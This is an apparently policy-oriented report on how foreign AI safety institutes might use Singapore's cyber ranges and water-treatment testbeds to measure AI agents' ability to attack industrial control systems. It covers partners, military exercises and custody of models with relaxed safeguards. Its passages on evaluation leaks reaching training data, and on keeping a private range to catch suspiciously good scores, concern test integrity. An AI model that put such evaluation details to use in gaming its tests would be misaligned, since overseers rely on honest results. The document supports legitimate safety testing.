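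### Foreign users and partners so far

iTrust has worked with foreigners almost from the start. By 2015 its partners included MIT and Imperial College, and in 2016 iTrust reported a research agreement between SUTD and TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Its contests then let foreign teams attack the plants, first in person and later remotely.

The armed forces also have many foreign partners, but they train with them rather than rent facilities to them. In February 2026 Singapore was the hub for Defence Cyber Marvel, an exercise run by the British Army Cyber Association. MINDEF's *Singapore’s Digital and Intelligence Service Participates in Multilateral Cyber Defence Exercise* (2026) reports more than 2,500 participants from 29 nations, some in Singapore and others connecting from abroad. Janes (2026) reports that 36 teams took part and that Singapore was hosting for the first time. DIS and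 the British forces defended as one team. Neither account states that the exercise used CyTEC's range.

Two months later, DIS led a team with Latvia's National Guard in Locked Shields. MINDEF's *Digital and Intelligence Service Concludes Participation in Multinational Exercise Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that the home affairs ministry, the Energy Market Authority and IMDA joined the team for the first time. Civilian agencies can therefore join a military exercise with a foreign partner, as they would need to do in an AI test involving both civilian and military agencies.

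Singapore plans to host the first ASEAN Regional Cyber Exercise in 2027, for military teams from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, alongside the fifth Digital Defence Symposium. MINDEF's *Defence Officials and Experts Discuss Building Digital and Information Resilience* (2026) describes the exercise as hands-on and technical. DIS will organise it with an ASEAN defence centre for cybersecurity and information. AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore took over the chair of the ASEAN defence ministers' meetings on 29 October. Singapore will therefore be well placed to shape the exercise.

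CSA works with civilian teams. Its *CERTs from ASEAN member states gather in Singapore for the first time* describes the first in-person edition of an annual drill for the region's incident response teams, held at a new ASEAN facility. According to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, Singapore spreads its exercises across many partners to avoid seeming aligned with one bloc.

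Singapore's formal agreements are spread just as widely. *Singapore renews MoU with Australia to enhance Cyber Security Cooperation* (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore [CSA], 2026) records that the two countries renewed their cyber security agreement in February. In July, their officials held a dialogue that also drew on a separate agreement on AI, according to Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). In October, CSA announced agreements with Poland and India and discussed AI-related risks with the United States. It also committed S$30 million over five years to training and cooperation in the region.

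Singapore has agreements with AI companies too. CRN Asia's *CSA Singapore announces partnerships with Google, AWS and TRM Labs on cybersecurity* (2025) reports that Google and AWS would supply CSA with AI-driven threat intelligence. MDDI's *Singapore signs first Memorandum of Understanding with OpenAI* (2026) announced a joint initiative in May. Singapore International Cyber Week's *AI Security Roundtable* (2026) lists a closed-door discussion of AI-enabled threats that OpenAI, CSA and a British government department scheduled for 13 October.

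A sandbox with Google is the closest thing to practical testing. CSA's *AI Agents* explains that CSA, GovTech and IMDA used it to study how agents behave in practice and what unintended consequences they might have. That work concerned agents in public services, so it gives little indication of whether the same partners would want to measure attacks.

No official body appears to have proposed opening the ranges or plants to foreign AI tests. CSA's ten newest press releases, dated 13 October to 13 November 2026, contain no such plan, and MINDEF says CyTEC's future links to overseas partners are for defence exercises. A foreign institute would have to make the first approach, which it could do in four ways.

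### Renting the SUTD plants

The simplest way for foreign testers to use the plants is to send iTrust a booking request. iTrust would decide, perhaps after consulting the university's management. It already offers the plants to governments and companies, which is a strong precedent for approving such a request.

However, it does not appear to have let an autonomous agent attack them, and it might reasonably require physical limits, a staff member at an emergency stop, and an agreement on who pays for repairs.

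Time is the main obstacle to a full test. A pilot of about six attempts would be far easier to arrange and would show whether iTrust can supervise an agent safely and whether the contract works.

### Copying an emulated range

Singapore could instead give other AI institutes copies of a range so that each could test models on its own servers. iTrust (2021) reports doing something similar for Locked Shields that year, replicating SWaT's software twin across 22 systems so that every blue team could defend its own. The universities that own the software would decide whether to release it, and Singapore Customs would rule on any part that needed a permit.

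Identical copies would also avoid some of the mismatch between the scenarios that Singapore and South Korea built separately.

Secrecy is the main obstacle. If each of ten institutes had a 2 per cent chance of leaking the range in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

*1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18*

The 2 per cent figure is invented, but the risk of a leak grows with every copy, and a leaked range could end up in a model's training data. Singapore could keep the files at NCL and let the institutes connect to them, which would protect the range but take up capacity on NCL's servers. Or it could share one version widely and keep a second version private, with different passwords and routes, to check suspiciously good scores.

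This route makes the most of Singapore's strengths if iTrust checks the shared twin against the real plant, which a foreign institute could not easily do at home.

### A joint test under Singapore AISI

Singapore AISI could propose an intrusion test to its partners in the international network. The owners of the ranges, the developers of any closed models, and IMDA, which handles the institute's dealings with other countries, would have to agree. The precedent is the network's third joint exercise, which Seah and colleagues reported.

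Singapore may lack access to the most advanced AI models. In June 2026 it was still looking for ways to get access to them for testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026), which linked the effort to concern about Claude Mythos Preview. Under the resulting agreement, IMDA and Microsoft will develop evaluation methods and a policy framework for trusted access, Malay Mail (2026) reports. By contrast, Microsoft's agreements with the American and British institutes include work on testing its own frontier models, according to its announcement, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

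A partner could fill that gap. UK AISI has the models and experience of running intrusion tests, while Singapore has the plants and people who have practised defending them. The two countries divided the work in a similar way in the third joint exercise. A partnership like this is the most promising route to a test whose results several governments would trust, although it needs the most approvals.

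### Using military links

MINDEF could add AI agents to a multinational exercise or let a close partner connect to CyTEC. The ministry would decide this together with its foreign counterpart. Defence Cyber Marvel is a precedent for involving foreign partners, and CIDeX 2026 is one for using AI attackers.

CyTEC may also be better suited to repeated tests than the lack of published information suggests. The job advertisement asks for experience with VMware, whose virtual machines are easy to save and restore, and the duties include connecting virtual networks to OT testbeds and digital twins.

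Outsiders would find a military test the hardest to learn from, because a foreign force would probably want to keep its defenders' mistakes as private as MINDEF keeps the results of CIDeX. Military testing makes sense for allies who want to know how their own teams cope with AI attackers, but it would do little to help a civilian institute that has to justify a public judgement about a model.

### What Singapore would bring

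The best reason for a foreign institute to use Singapore's facilities is that they include working plants, with staff who have run attacks on them since 2015. The institute would therefore not have to damage its own pumps while learning to run such attacks.

Singapore's record of joint testing is also an advantage, but mostly an organisational one, because Singapore AISI has not shown that it can run a cyber range.

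Singapore maintains contact with both Washington and Beijing. American and Chinese participants attend its Digital Defence Symposium, and Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Singapore International Cyber Week 2024* (2024) observed an effort to balance the two countries' interests at CSA's annual conference. But attending the same event involves far less cooperation than sharing an attack log, so diplomacy is a weaker argument than it first appears. Neither country took part in the network's third joint exercise.

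Singapore's defence ties may also become harder to present as neutral. The country will work with Washington and its neighbours on a US–ASEAN defence framework in 2027, according to The Star's *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-Asean defence framework amid regional sensitivities* (2026). Testers could still make modest use of Singapore's position by starting with openly available models from both countries, which they can test without the developers' permission.

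### Objections and possible answers

iTrust, like CyTEC, has military ties, so a foreign developer might fear that logs of its model's best attacks would reach the armed forces. Singapore can answer that such ties are normal, since Microsoft's agreements with the American and British institutes also cover national security risks. iTrust has also admitted foreign teams and released data despite its origins. A developer should still ask for a written list of who may see the logs, and a promise that the armed forces will not be on it without the developer's consent.

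A second worry is that an attack developed on a replica might also work on a real utility with the same controllers. SWaT's layout is already public, but a newly discovered flaw in a manufacturer's controller could expose utilities far beyond Singapore that use the same model. The testers could publish scores and withhold the attack commands, but they would have to agree beforehand who tells the manufacturer and how long to wait before telling anyone else.

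Custody of the model may be the hardest point to negotiate. Developers will want to know who can use a version with relaxed safeguards, and from where. The home institute could keep the access key and run the controlling program itself, so that only commands reached Singapore. The host would still see those commands, which it needs to do to protect a plant from the agent. Both sides could keep identical, time-stamped logs, making it hard for either to alter an embarrassing result later. Using an open model for the first test would postpone the access problem while the two sides tried out the other arrangements.

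SUTD's plants also serve students, paying users and an annual contest, so iTrust is unlikely to make them available whenever a new model needs testing. The institutes could do the emulated runs first, then book the plant for a fixed week later in the year. The plant results would arrive too late to influence that model's release, but in time to correct the twin before the next release.
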